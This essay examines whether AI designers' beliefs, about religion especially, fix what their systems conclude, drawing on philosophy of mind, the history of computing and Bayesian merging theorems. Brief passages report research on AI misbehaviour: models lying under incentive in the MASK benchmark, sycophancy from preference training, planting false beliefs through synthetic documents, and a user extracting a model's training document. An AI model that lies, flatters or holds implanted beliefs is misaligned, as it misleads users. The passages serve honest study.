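# Do a designer's beliefs limit what an AI system can conclude for itself, including about religion?

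## What would it mean for an AI to reach a conclusion of its own?

The people who build AI systems hold beliefs about the world, about right and wrong, and in many cases about God. They choose how a system reasons, what data it learns from, what goals it pursues and what instructions it follows. Philosophers of computing have long asked whether these choices confine the system to what its makers already think. The question arises for facts and values as well as for religion. "Designer" here means anyone whose choices shape the system: the programmers, the company and its owner, the people who rate its answers, and the governments that set its rules.

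Suppose a team of devout believers and a team of atheists each build an AI by the same method and ask it whether God exists. The believers' AI answers yes, and the atheists' AI answers no.

Both machines may have thought for themselves even though their answers differ. Two historians who trained under different teachers may read the same archive differently, and nobody infers that neither of them was thinking. Agreement would not prove much either, because if both teams had used the same library, any slant in it would appear in both answers without either team noticing. Still, the difference is a reason to worry. Whether God exists does not depend on who built the machine, so if "God" means the same thing in both answers, at least one of them is false. Yet the builders' own convictions seem to have determined which answer each machine gave.

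For the teams' beliefs to make a difference, "the same method" must leave some choices to each team. If both teams made exactly the same choices, their machines would differ only by chance.

### Where a designer's beliefs can enter

The rules of inference and the system's priors are among these blanks. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a claim before seeing the evidence. A team that builds an explicitly probabilistic reasoner may have to enter a prior for God's existence, and the atheists would presumably enter a lower one. How far later evidence can reduce the difference can be calculated. Today's language models have no line of code that holds such a number. Designers' beliefs influence them mostly in other ways, which are easier to see from how a company makes a model.

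A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In pretraining, the first stage of making such a model, the developer feeds it the opening of a passage, say from a Wikipedia article, and the model predicts the next word. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. This repeats across a very large body of text.

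Somebody chooses the text a model is trained on, and *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives some idea of how much that choice can affect the model. Researchers trained models on machine-written documents that asserted false facts. A person who spots a forgery can set it aside, but training on these documents changed what a model from Meta's Llama family treated as true, even though it rated the documents in many subject areas as highly artificial.

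Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. In the most common version, the model produces several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A second model, trained to predict the ratings, usually does some of the rating. Herrmann and Levinstein write that these methods make models "get better at telling users what they want to hear". The beliefs of the raters, and of whoever wrote their instructions, also influence the model's answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, note that tuning meant to adjust a model's political leaning can also introduce new biases, depending on the supervisors' preferences.

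Some companies write down the principles they want a model to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. The document is crucial to training, though the company concedes that the models' behaviour might not always match it. Anthropic has Claude generate practice conversations from the constitution and rank possible responses, and can then train later versions on the results. One sentence about religion in such a document could therefore influence many training examples.

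The system prompt, which comes later still, is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation starts. It does not change the model's internal numbers, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts an episode that shows how this differs from training. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values. The document was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training.

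So the two teams could use identical software at every stage and still build different AI systems. One might recruit its raters from a congregation and the other from a humanist society, without either team intending any bias.

### What the two machines might disagree about

If one machine answers yes and the other answers no, they may differ in what they represent as true, in what they value, or only in what they output.

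Asking what an AI has concluded can mean two things. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that someone who asks an agent about an uncertain matter may want to know what it believes to be the case, or may want its credence, the probability it gives to each possibility. If their builders demanded a one-word answer, two AIs that gave a claim probabilities of 52% and 48% might answer yes and no, even though they would hardly disagree.

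Researchers can measure, within limits, the gap between what a model represents and what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 language models on statements with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gave the model an incentive to state a falsehood. Others asked about the same fact neutrally, three times, with two more indirect questions when the answer was yes or no. The researchers treated a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief, and counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted it. Lying rates ranged from 27% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, though newer models have long since replaced those tested. The result of more lasting interest is that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

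Ren and colleagues left out subjective and widely debated questions, so they did not test anything like the existence of God. But the part of their method that measures honesty compares one of a model's answers with another, so it needs no agreed truth and could in principle be tried on religion. If a company told its model to affirm the owner's creed, such a test might show that the instruction had changed the model's statements but not the answers it gives when asked neutrally. It is less certain that those neutral answers show what the model holds true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that researchers in some cases lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses as true, and that honesty then has no operational definition.

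The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), following David Hume, argues in *The Value Loading Problem* that an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs about the world do not. For any mind that prefers one outcome to another, one can describe a slightly different mind with the opposite preference. Both teams' machines might represent God as real, and one might encourage prayer while the other did nothing about it. Value loading, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the task of getting intended goals or values into an AI system so that it acts on them. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, phrases the problem as "how do you cause an AI to pursue your goals?" This leaves open whether such values also narrow what a system can come to believe.

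### The word "belief"

Some researchers object to saying that language models have beliefs. According to *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), a language model's basic function is to continue a text in a statistically likely way, and a simple question-answering system built on one does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. The paper accepts that the idea of belief at least makes sense for a larger system with a language model inside it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further, arguing that these systems output exactly what their architecture and data dictate, so they can neither lie nor make truthful claims. If that is right, the two teams' machines do not disagree about God, because neither has claimed anything.

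Herrmann and Levinstein think the argument from next-word prediction confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in some domains, some of the time. Training that rewards prediction could likewise produce a model that tracks the truth because doing so helps it predict. They offer this only as a live hypothesis, and they set out four requirements that an internal state should meet, to some degree, to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, it should be coherent (the model does not mark a claim and its denial as both true), it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to settle what to output. They also say that existing attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal activity have failed because researchers were looking for the wrong thing.

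Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes the debate as a stalemate and argues for a middle position, that internal representations drive part of what these models do. This is a weaker claim than saying the models have beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that it may be hard to get from representation to belief, because a representation that does not guide behaviour stably from one prompt to the next is a poor candidate for a belief.

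We can ask how designers affect an AI system's conclusions without settling whether it really has beliefs. This section uses "belief" in the modest sense given by Ren and colleagues: the answer a system gives when nothing presses it to say otherwise, provided that its answers to related questions fit. Aldahoul and colleagues similarly use a model's "ideology" as shorthand for regularities in its answers, and they stress that those answers depend heavily on the wording and on the role the prompt assigns. A model that affirms God's existence when asked one way and denies it when asked another has no belief on the matter even in this modest sense, so it has no conclusion whose independence we could assess.

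### Novel, programmer-independent and endorsed conclusions

Even if a machine holds a stable belief, people can mean quite different things when they say the belief is or isn't the machine's own.

People who say an AI reached a conclusion of its own may mean that the conclusion is novel, in that the designers did not hold or foresee it. They may mean that it is programmer-independent, so the system would have reached it even if designers with other beliefs had built it by the same method. Or they may mean that the system endorses the conclusion and still accepts it after examining how it came to hold it.

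A conclusion can be new without being the AI's own. Suppose the devout team builds in the premise that a certain chronicle contains no errors. Their machine combines the chronicle with astronomical tables and concludes that a particular battle took place on the day of an eclipse, which nobody on the team had suspected. The atheists' machine lacks the premise and would not have reached this conclusion. The devout team's machine might drop the conclusion if it found that the premise rested only on the team's word.

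A pocket calculator gives 144 for 12 times 12 no matter who programmed it, but this surprises nobody, and the calculator cannot examine how it reaches its answers.

As an example of endorsement alone, suppose the atheists' machine holds that there is no God, as its builders always have. It traces this conclusion to the books they selected, reviews the selection, judges it fair and keeps the conclusion. The devout team's machine might review its own books in the same way and keep the opposite conclusion.

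The two-team example is a test of programmer-independence. If the machines give opposite answers, and the difference isn't due to chance, then neither answer is programmer-independent, even if one of them is correct. The test doesn't show whether either conclusion is novel or endorsed.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early design study for a benevolent AI, ties what it calls "programmer-independence" to convergence. A system converges when it makes the same choice under two different conditions, just as 2 + 65 and 3 + 64 both give 67. In one example, programmers tell a traffic controller about four thousand times, one vehicle at a time, that the vehicle should travel at 40 miles per hour. They then say, with a stated confidence of 0.001%, that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39. The controller still rates 40 as more likely because it has learned the pattern. Yudkowsky calls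 this a tiny amount of independence, but concedes in a footnote that data from the programmers still completely determined the decision. The controller has gained some independence from further interventions, but not from who the programmers were. A team that had said 30 four thousand times would have produced a controller that favored 30 just as strongly.

Endorsement looks more promising as a way out of a designer's mistakes, and in 2001 Yudkowsky was confident about it. He wrote that if a programmer's unconscious preconception distorted a belief given to a young AI, the AI would grow up, test the belief, find it wrong and correct it. He acknowledged that a young AI's trust in its programmers is circular, because it learns from them that programmers are reliable. But he argued that the circularity does no harm if the programmers really are reliable, and that it limits trust in any case.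 An AI that learns enough about human nature to see a 0.2% chance that its programmers have vastly overstated all their confidences will not be more than 99.8% confident in a claim on their word alone.

This scheme assumes that the AI weighs what its programmers tell it as evidence. The Llama result in *Believe It or Not* suggests that training on documents can bypass this weighing. As Yudkowsky says, the scheme also needs the programmers' errors about a particular question to be roughly independent of their errors about how to check for errors. That condition is hard to meet for religion, because a team's view of God may well be correlated with its view of what counts as evidence for God. If the devout team's machine has learnt to give weight to religious experience and the atheists' machine has learnt to discount it, each can examine its own conclusion, find no error and endorse it.

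## Is a conclusion the machine's own if people built the machine?

According to one old view of computers, a machine's ability to examine its own beliefs makes no difference to whether its conclusions are its own, because its makers put that ability into it too. The view goes back to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In *Notes by the Translator*, which she added to the article, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

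The rest of the passage, reproduced in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, is less dismissive. Lovelace wrote that the engine's job is to make available what we already know and that it cannot anticipate mathematical truths. But she expected that putting mathematics into a form the engine could handle would shed new light on the subject. In another note she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could state the rules of harmony in a suitable form. She expected new things to come out of the engine but denied that it would be their source. An essay in The American Scholar still defends roughly her position, arguing that a computer cannot think and is valuable for that very reason, since it preserves our own thoughts in a form that can run.

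### Turing's replies and the child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's remark a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching. He also reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He anticipated the objection that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine, and answered that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

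Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since dice can surprise us too. Turing's explanation of why people expect no surprises from machines is more useful. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. People who know the axioms of mathematics still have to work out what follows from them.

At the end of the paper, Turing proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought might be easier than programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The teacher would use rewards, punishments and more direct instruction. The first child machine would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would try others and keep the better ones. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's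 judgement in place of natural selection.

Turing expected the teacher of a child machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do does not fit the child machine very well. The teacher still chooses and gives the lessons, but may have no idea how to order what the pupil does afterwards.

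Turing also asked whether a machine could do more with an idea than respond and then stop. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile the disturbance grows, and a few human minds seem to work this way, with one idea leading to a whole theory. He did not claim to have shown that a machine could do the same, and he called these comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief".

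### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, people had a working machine to argue about. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the popular saying that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous.

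Wiener's main example was a program that played draughts (checkers). The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review its past games. It works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, then uses them in later play. According to Wiener, such machines could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He granted that the list of factors they could use might be rigid, but he saw originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

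Wiener expected that people could, in principle, eventually work out how any machine behaves, but this might take them years, while the machine might finish its task in seconds. With this kind of programming, the designer no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the program's author, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives an abridged passage from it. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version in which Samuel contradicts Wiener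 by name.

By 1964 Samuel's program consistently beat him. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports that Samuel had given it one routine for remembering past positions and their outcomes, and another for improving how it judged positions. Samuel insisted that it won only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Burck adds that any computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it.

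The program was weaker than its reputation. It won one game against a player named Robert Nealey in a publicised 1962 match, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that people came to exaggerate the achievement. For the dispute with Wiener, though, it matters only whether the program could beat Samuel, its designer.

Neither man persuaded the other, though Wiener had once been closer to Samuel's view. In 1952 he wrote that the dangers of machines came from our own stupidity in material form, not from an independent will. In draft comments on that paper, Samuel (1981) held that its conclusion was still valid and complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Samuel could be right that the machine had no will of its own even if Wiener was right that its maker no longer understood how it reached its conclusions.

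### Does a conclusion belong to whoever supplied the premises?

To show that a machine's conclusions are really its designer's, Samuel's argument needs more than the claim that they follow from the machine's program and data. It also needs the claim that whatever follows from someone's inputs is that person's conclusion, which we do not accept when people do the reasoning. Mathematicians have proved theorems from Euclid's axioms that he never thought of, and we do not count those theorems as his conclusions.

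The same is true of draughts. Samuel knew the rules and had written both of the program's learning routines, so in a sense he had everything he needed to find its best moves, but he lost to it because he had not found them.

"Put in" is also ambiguous. A designer who connects a computer to a telescope does not put in the positions of the stars. The designer of a language model chooses the text it learns from, but millions of other people wrote that text, and many of them disagree with the designer. Choosing a machine's data gives a designer a lot of influence over its conclusions, but the designer can do this without knowing what the machine will find.

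"Logical consequence" can also mean either that a program's code and input determine its output or that the output follows logically from the input. Suppose a program that looks for patterns in reports of sightings receives a thousand reports of white swans and prints "All swans are white." The code and the reports determined this output, but the claim does not follow from the reports, and it is false. Nobody put the false claim in, and the program did not malfunction. Any machine that learns from examples generalizes beyond them in this way, so it can be right or wrong about matters on which its designers had no view.

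Samuel knew his argument depended on a difference between machines and people. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers of AI, were willing to accept something like the second view. According to Burck, they held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program us at birth and the rest depends on how we absorb our experiences. If they were right, Samuel's argument would imply that people's conclusions aren't their own either.

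Many people, including many religious believers, think that humans have a freedom that no mechanism has. Turing considered a related theological objection, that God gives souls to people and not to machines. Someone who holds such a view can reject Newell and Simon's comparison. But whether a belief is one's own does not seem to depend on free will. A juror who finds the evidence overwhelming cannot simply decide to remain unconvinced, and nobody would say that her verdict is therefore not her own.

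Samuel also allowed one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. The machines he had in mind strengthened their own connections after successful responses, as the brain presumably does. Today's language models also learn by adjusting the strengths of connections, although they are not copies of a brain and they run as ordinary software. Their outputs still follow from the program, the data and any random numbers the software uses. So if a machine of this kind could be independent, the fact that its outputs follow from program and data does not rule out independence.

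### What a new proof shows

Results that nobody knew beforehand are the clearest counterexamples to the saying that a machine returns only what people put in. Burck describes an early example from 1956, when the Logic Theory Program, by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, found its own proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The theorems were already known, but at least one of the program's proofs was shorter and more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's.

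AI systems have solved problems to which mathematicians had no answer. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and the research institute Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) includes some that AI has solved. Such claims need checking, because in October 2025 people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems when it had found the solutions in published papers. But where a problem really was open, the designers cannot have put the solution into the system, because they did not know it.

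This is enough to establish novelty. A solution to an Erdős problem is probably programmer-independent too, because a proof is valid whether the atheists' machine or the devout team's machine produces it, and either team can check it line by line. That is mainly a fact about mathematics, however. People who disagree about God can agree on whether a proof is valid, but they have no comparable procedure for checking an answer about God. An AI that solves Erdős problems might therefore still repeat its builders' view of religion.

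The rigid list of factors that Wiener remarked on limits what a draughts program can discover. It can learn that mobility is worth more than its programmer thought, but it cannot discover that some other feature of the board matters if nobody has given it a way to represent that feature. Someone might likewise build a machine that draws new inferences from historical documents but has no way to give any weight to testimony about miracles. It could be original about almost everything else in those documents, but it would never conclude that a miracle had occurred.

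### Beliefs that come from an upbringing

If a conclusion can be novel and still depend on who built the machine, that dependence needs to be examined separately from novelty. Philosophers have examined this kind of dependence mostly in people, whose beliefs also depend on where they grew up and who taught them.

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, describes the worry in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. There he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, rejected the distinction, and so did most people of Cohen's generation who studied there. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. He thought he had good arguments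 for his view, but he would probably have been just as satisfied with the opposite arguments if he had gone to Harvard, and having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Cohen also imagines identical twins separated at birth, one of whom grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. When they meet, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had changed places as babies, they would very likely have changed religions. This resembles the case of the two teams' machines, except that the twins' parents did not build them.

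One might answer that a belief's origin has nothing to do with whether it is true. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and benzene does have a ring structure.

This is correct, but it does not answer Cohen, who never claimed that the distinction was false because he had learned it at Oxford. Discovering where a belief came from can take away our reason for holding it without showing that it is false. Suppose someone looks at a clock that reads ten past four and then learns that it stopped last week. It may still be ten past four, but she has lost her only reason for thinking so. Chemists, however, have a reason to believe in the benzene ring apart from Kekulé's dream, because they have tested it since.

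In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White is sceptical that learning what caused a belief is, by itself, much reason to doubt it. He thinks much of the trouble in cases like Cohen's comes from disagreement. Capable people at Harvard examined the same question and reached the opposite view, which would be a problem for Cohen even if he knew nothing about how either group had formed its opinion. The fact that someone could easily have believed something else is not always a problem either. A train passenger may sit next to an astronomer and learn from him how far away a certain star is. She would not have known this if she had chosen another seat, but she has no reason to doubt it.

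Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) gives more weight to learning what caused a belief. In her test, we set aside the belief and whatever depends on it, then ask whether what we learned about its origin gives us good independent reason to think we are mistaken. To the extent that it does, we should become less confident. She distinguishes this test from a stricter demand that we give up any belief whose reliability we cannot establish independently. That demand would rule out almost every belief, since we cannot show that our senses are reliable without at some point using them.

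The test is easy to apply to the philosopher Richard Joyce's example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns she has taken the pill should set her belief aside and look the battle up, because the pill would have given her the same belief whoever had won. The false documents in *Believe It or Not* acted rather like such a pill on the Llama model.

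### The child and the model

Suppose a woman raised in a faith learns how strongly upbringing predicts religion. Following Vavova, she sets her belief aside for the moment. She still knows that families all over the world raise their children in creeds that contradict one another, and that the children tend to grow up confident in them. Where the creeds conflict, most of these children must be wrong. This looks like an independent reason to be less sure of the doctrines peculiar to her own church. It is a weaker reason to doubt what most of the creeds share, such as the belief that there is a God. Someone who grew up among atheists and never questioned their view should apply the same test to it.

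The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga offers a serious reply in *Pluralism: A Defense of Religious Exclusivism* (1995). He admits that he would probably have held other beliefs if he had been born elsewhere. But so would the critic who thinks that no single religion should claim to be right, since that opinion is also common in some places and times and rare in others. If an accident of birth were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the critic's too. A believer can add that if God exists, he may well make himself known through families and churches. In that case, a believer who sets aside everything she believes about God also sets aside her best information about which upbringings are reliable.

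Plantinga's point defeats the crude argument that a belief is worthless if one would have lacked it elsewhere. It is less effective against Vavova's test, which requires a reason to suspect error. One weakness of the believer's addition is that members of rival faiths can say the same of their own churches with equal sincerity. How confident the woman should remain therefore depends mostly on whether she has reasons that do not depend on her upbringing. She might have examined the historical arguments as an adult, or had an experience she finds hard to explain otherwise. She will want to know whether someone without her upbringing would find those reasons persuasive.

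A trained model can apply the same test. Suppose the atheists' machine learns that the devout team used the same method to build a machine that affirms God's existence. If the atheists' machine sets its own answer aside, it still knows that the method gives opposite answers depending on who uses it. Unless it has some independent reason to think its own builders made the better choices, it should become less confident in its answer. The same goes for the devout team's machine.

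Cohen could only guess what he would have believed if he had enrolled at Harvard in 1961. A company can test how training affects a model's conclusions by training a second model on other texts, with other raters, and comparing the answers, although this would be expensive for a large model.

### An agent designed to reach a set outcome

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a designer who, unlike a parent, knows how the person she creates will turn out. In his zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to take place in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws and the present state of the world to create a zygote, a fertilised egg, in a woman named Mary. It will grow into a man, Ernie, who after thirty years will deliberate rationally,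 judge a certain act to be best and perform it, bringing about the event. Diana does not interfere with him after creating the zygote.

The argument's first premise is that Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible, because of how Diana produced him. The second is that there is no significant difference in freedom or responsibility between Ernie and anyone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe acts freely or is morally responsible. Mele does not claim that the argument settles the matter.

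Compatibilists, who think that freedom and determinism can both be real, usually reject the first premise. John Martin Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011), compares Ernie with a child whom a couple conceive in the usual way. The couple might have had elaborate plans for the child or none, and it would be strange if that determined whether he was responsible for something he did thirty years later. Ernie's responsibility depends on how he himself reasons and responds to reasons, and if he does this as well as other people do, his acts are his own.

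Now suppose Diana arranges Ernie's zygote so that at thirty, after careful thought, he will conclude that God exists. Fischer's reply seems to apply here too. We can say the conclusion is Ernie's because he weighed the arguments and endorses it when he looks back over them. But it is not novel, because Diana foresaw it, and a goddess with other plans would have made an Ernie who concluded the opposite.

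The compatibilist reply addresses whether Ernie's conclusion is his own, but not whether anyone else should trust it. If Diana chose the belief because she knew it to be true, Ernie is a good guide. If she chose it because it suited her, he would have reached it whether or not it was true, so his careful deliberation gives an onlooker no evidence about God. Ernie's reasoning could feel the same to him in both cases.

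### Where an AI system differs from a child

No AI company has Diana's foresight, and Wiener's point about designers losing track of how their machines reach conclusions is a reason to doubt that any soon will. But a company can get some of the same effect by training several versions of a model, asking each whether God exists, and releasing the one whose answer it prefers. This is Turing's search for a good child machine, with the experimenter selecting for a particular opinion. Parents cannot select a child's religion this way because they raise each child only once.

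A company also has finer control over what its model encounters. Parents may choose a school, but the child will meet neighbours and read books her parents have never heard of. A developer can in principle filter every document before training begins, and can return to an earlier saved version if training goes wrong. Developers have much less control over the results. They cannot look inside a model any more than parents can look inside a child, but parents at least know roughly what it is like to be a child from their own lives.

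Many parents deliberately raise their children to share their religion, so AI systems are not the only minds shaped on purpose. But nobody chose a child's genes for that purpose, and her teachers and friends will want different things for her. With an AI system, one organisation may set the goals for almost every stage of training. It may correct for its own biases better than a family would if it aims at accuracy, but if it aims at a particular answer, nothing else in the training may counteract that.

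The most important difference may be that a company can run one model as many identical copies. People who grow up in the same faith still vary. Some leave, and the others can use their disagreement as evidence. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are instead 101 copies of one model that all make the same judgement, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. Cohen began to worry because he knew philosophers who had been to Harvard and disagreed with him, but someone who consults only copies of the atheists' machine will find that they all agree, and could easily take this for confirmation.

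## Does enough evidence cancel the assumptions a designer started with?

On many questions, reasoners who start with very different assumptions will come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. This is statisticians' standard reply to the worry that starting assumptions decide a reasoner's conclusions. The evidence has to come from more observations, because more copies of one machine add nothing to what a single copy knows. But the amount of evidence needed can be very large, and no amount will settle some disagreements.

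Suppose each team builds a machine that reasons explicitly with probabilities, and asks it whether an old letter, supposedly by a fourth-century bishop, is genuine. The devout team enters a prior probability of 90% that it is genuine. The atheist team enters 1%, because they think monks forged many such letters.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 90% is odds of 9:1, and 1% is odds of 1:99. For a claim H and evidence E, the rule is:

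P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an ink test gives a result three times as probable for a genuine letter as for a forgery. The devout team's machine raises its odds that the letter is genuine from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96%. The atheists' machine goes from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%.

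Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total. Observations are independent if, once we know whether the letter is genuine, one result gives no further information about another. Ten scholars repeating one laboratory's report count as a single observation. The table shows the machines' final estimates, including those of a third machine whose builders started it with a zero probability that the letter is genuine.

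| Starting probability | After 10 observations with ratio 3 | After 10 with ratio 1.05 | After 100 with ratio 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9998% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 1.6% | 57% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten good clues make the difference between starting at 90% and starting at 1% almost irrelevant, but ten weak clues, such as slight preferences in word choice, hardly change anything. Even after a hundred weak clues, the atheists' machine still gives a probability close to 50%, and it would need 189 to reach 99%. The evidence multiplies both machines' odds by the same number, so in every column the odds from the devout team's machine are 891 times those from the atheists' machine. The machines agree in the end only because both probabilities get close to 100%.

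The third machine's probability stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But a machine that started at one in a billion would pass even odds after nineteen observations, each with a ratio of 3. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving zero probability to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

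Designers can break Cromwell's rule by leaving out an explanation, even if they never explicitly assign it a probability of zero. If the machine's list of explanations for a document contains only "the bishop wrote it" and "monks forged it", the possibility that the bishop's secretary wrote it has zero probability, and no test of the ink can change that.

### The same evidence, read in opposite ways

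So far both machines have given each observation the same weight, but their designers may disagree about that too. Suppose, for simplicity, that both machines start at 50%, and that a monastery's register mentions the letter ten times. The devout team believes the monks kept honest records, so its machine counts each entry as twice as probable if the letter is genuine. The atheists believe the monks were forgers who kept mentioning the letter to build up its reputation, so their machine counts each entry as twice as probable if the letter is a forgery. If both machines treat the entries as independent, the devout team's ends at 99.9% and the atheists' at 0.1%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more entries of the same sort would widen the gap.

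Yudkowsky gives a neater example in his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Someone draws nine balls from an urn and gets three red and six white. If we think the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random between 0 and 1, each red ball drawn makes red more likely on the next draw, and we should give the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. If we instead think the urn started with ten balls of each colour, each red ball drawn makes red less likely, and the chance is 7/11 because seven of the remaining eleven balls are red.

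Such disagreements can end if the designers leave the monks' honesty open. Suppose the atheists' machine starts with a 90% probability that the monks were dishonest, then checks ten of the register's entries about floods and deaths against other records. If honest monks are twice as likely as dishonest ones to produce an entry that checks out, ten confirmations raise the probability that the monks were honest from 10% to about 99%. The machine can then reassess what they wrote about the letter.

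The atheists might object that the monks had a strong reason to lie about a letter that brought in pilgrims, but none to lie about floods. A machine built on this view would give the confirmed floods little weight. The objection may well be right. But the machines now differ in how strongly they treat honesty on one subject as evidence of honesty on another, and the register contains much less evidence about that.

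### The merging theorem

Once a machine treats the monks' honesty, their motives and similar matters as hypotheses, its assumptions form one large prior over all the sequences of observations it might receive. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, two reasoners with different priors of this sort will come to agree. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem by saying that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data.

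QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out the exact version. Call the two priors P and Q. The condition is that whenever P gives an event zero probability, Q does too, which mathematicians write as Q ≪ P. In other words, P does not rule out anything that Q allows. After both reasoners have seen the same observations x₁ to xₙ, let

dₙ = sup | P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) |

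where A can be any event, including events about the whole endless future, and "sup" picks out the largest difference. So dₙ measures the worst disagreement left between them. If Q ≪ P, then dₙ shrinks to zero with Q-probability 1. If the condition also holds in the other direction, neither reasoner rules out what the other allows, and dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 by both reasoners' lights. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this as agreement on what events are possible.

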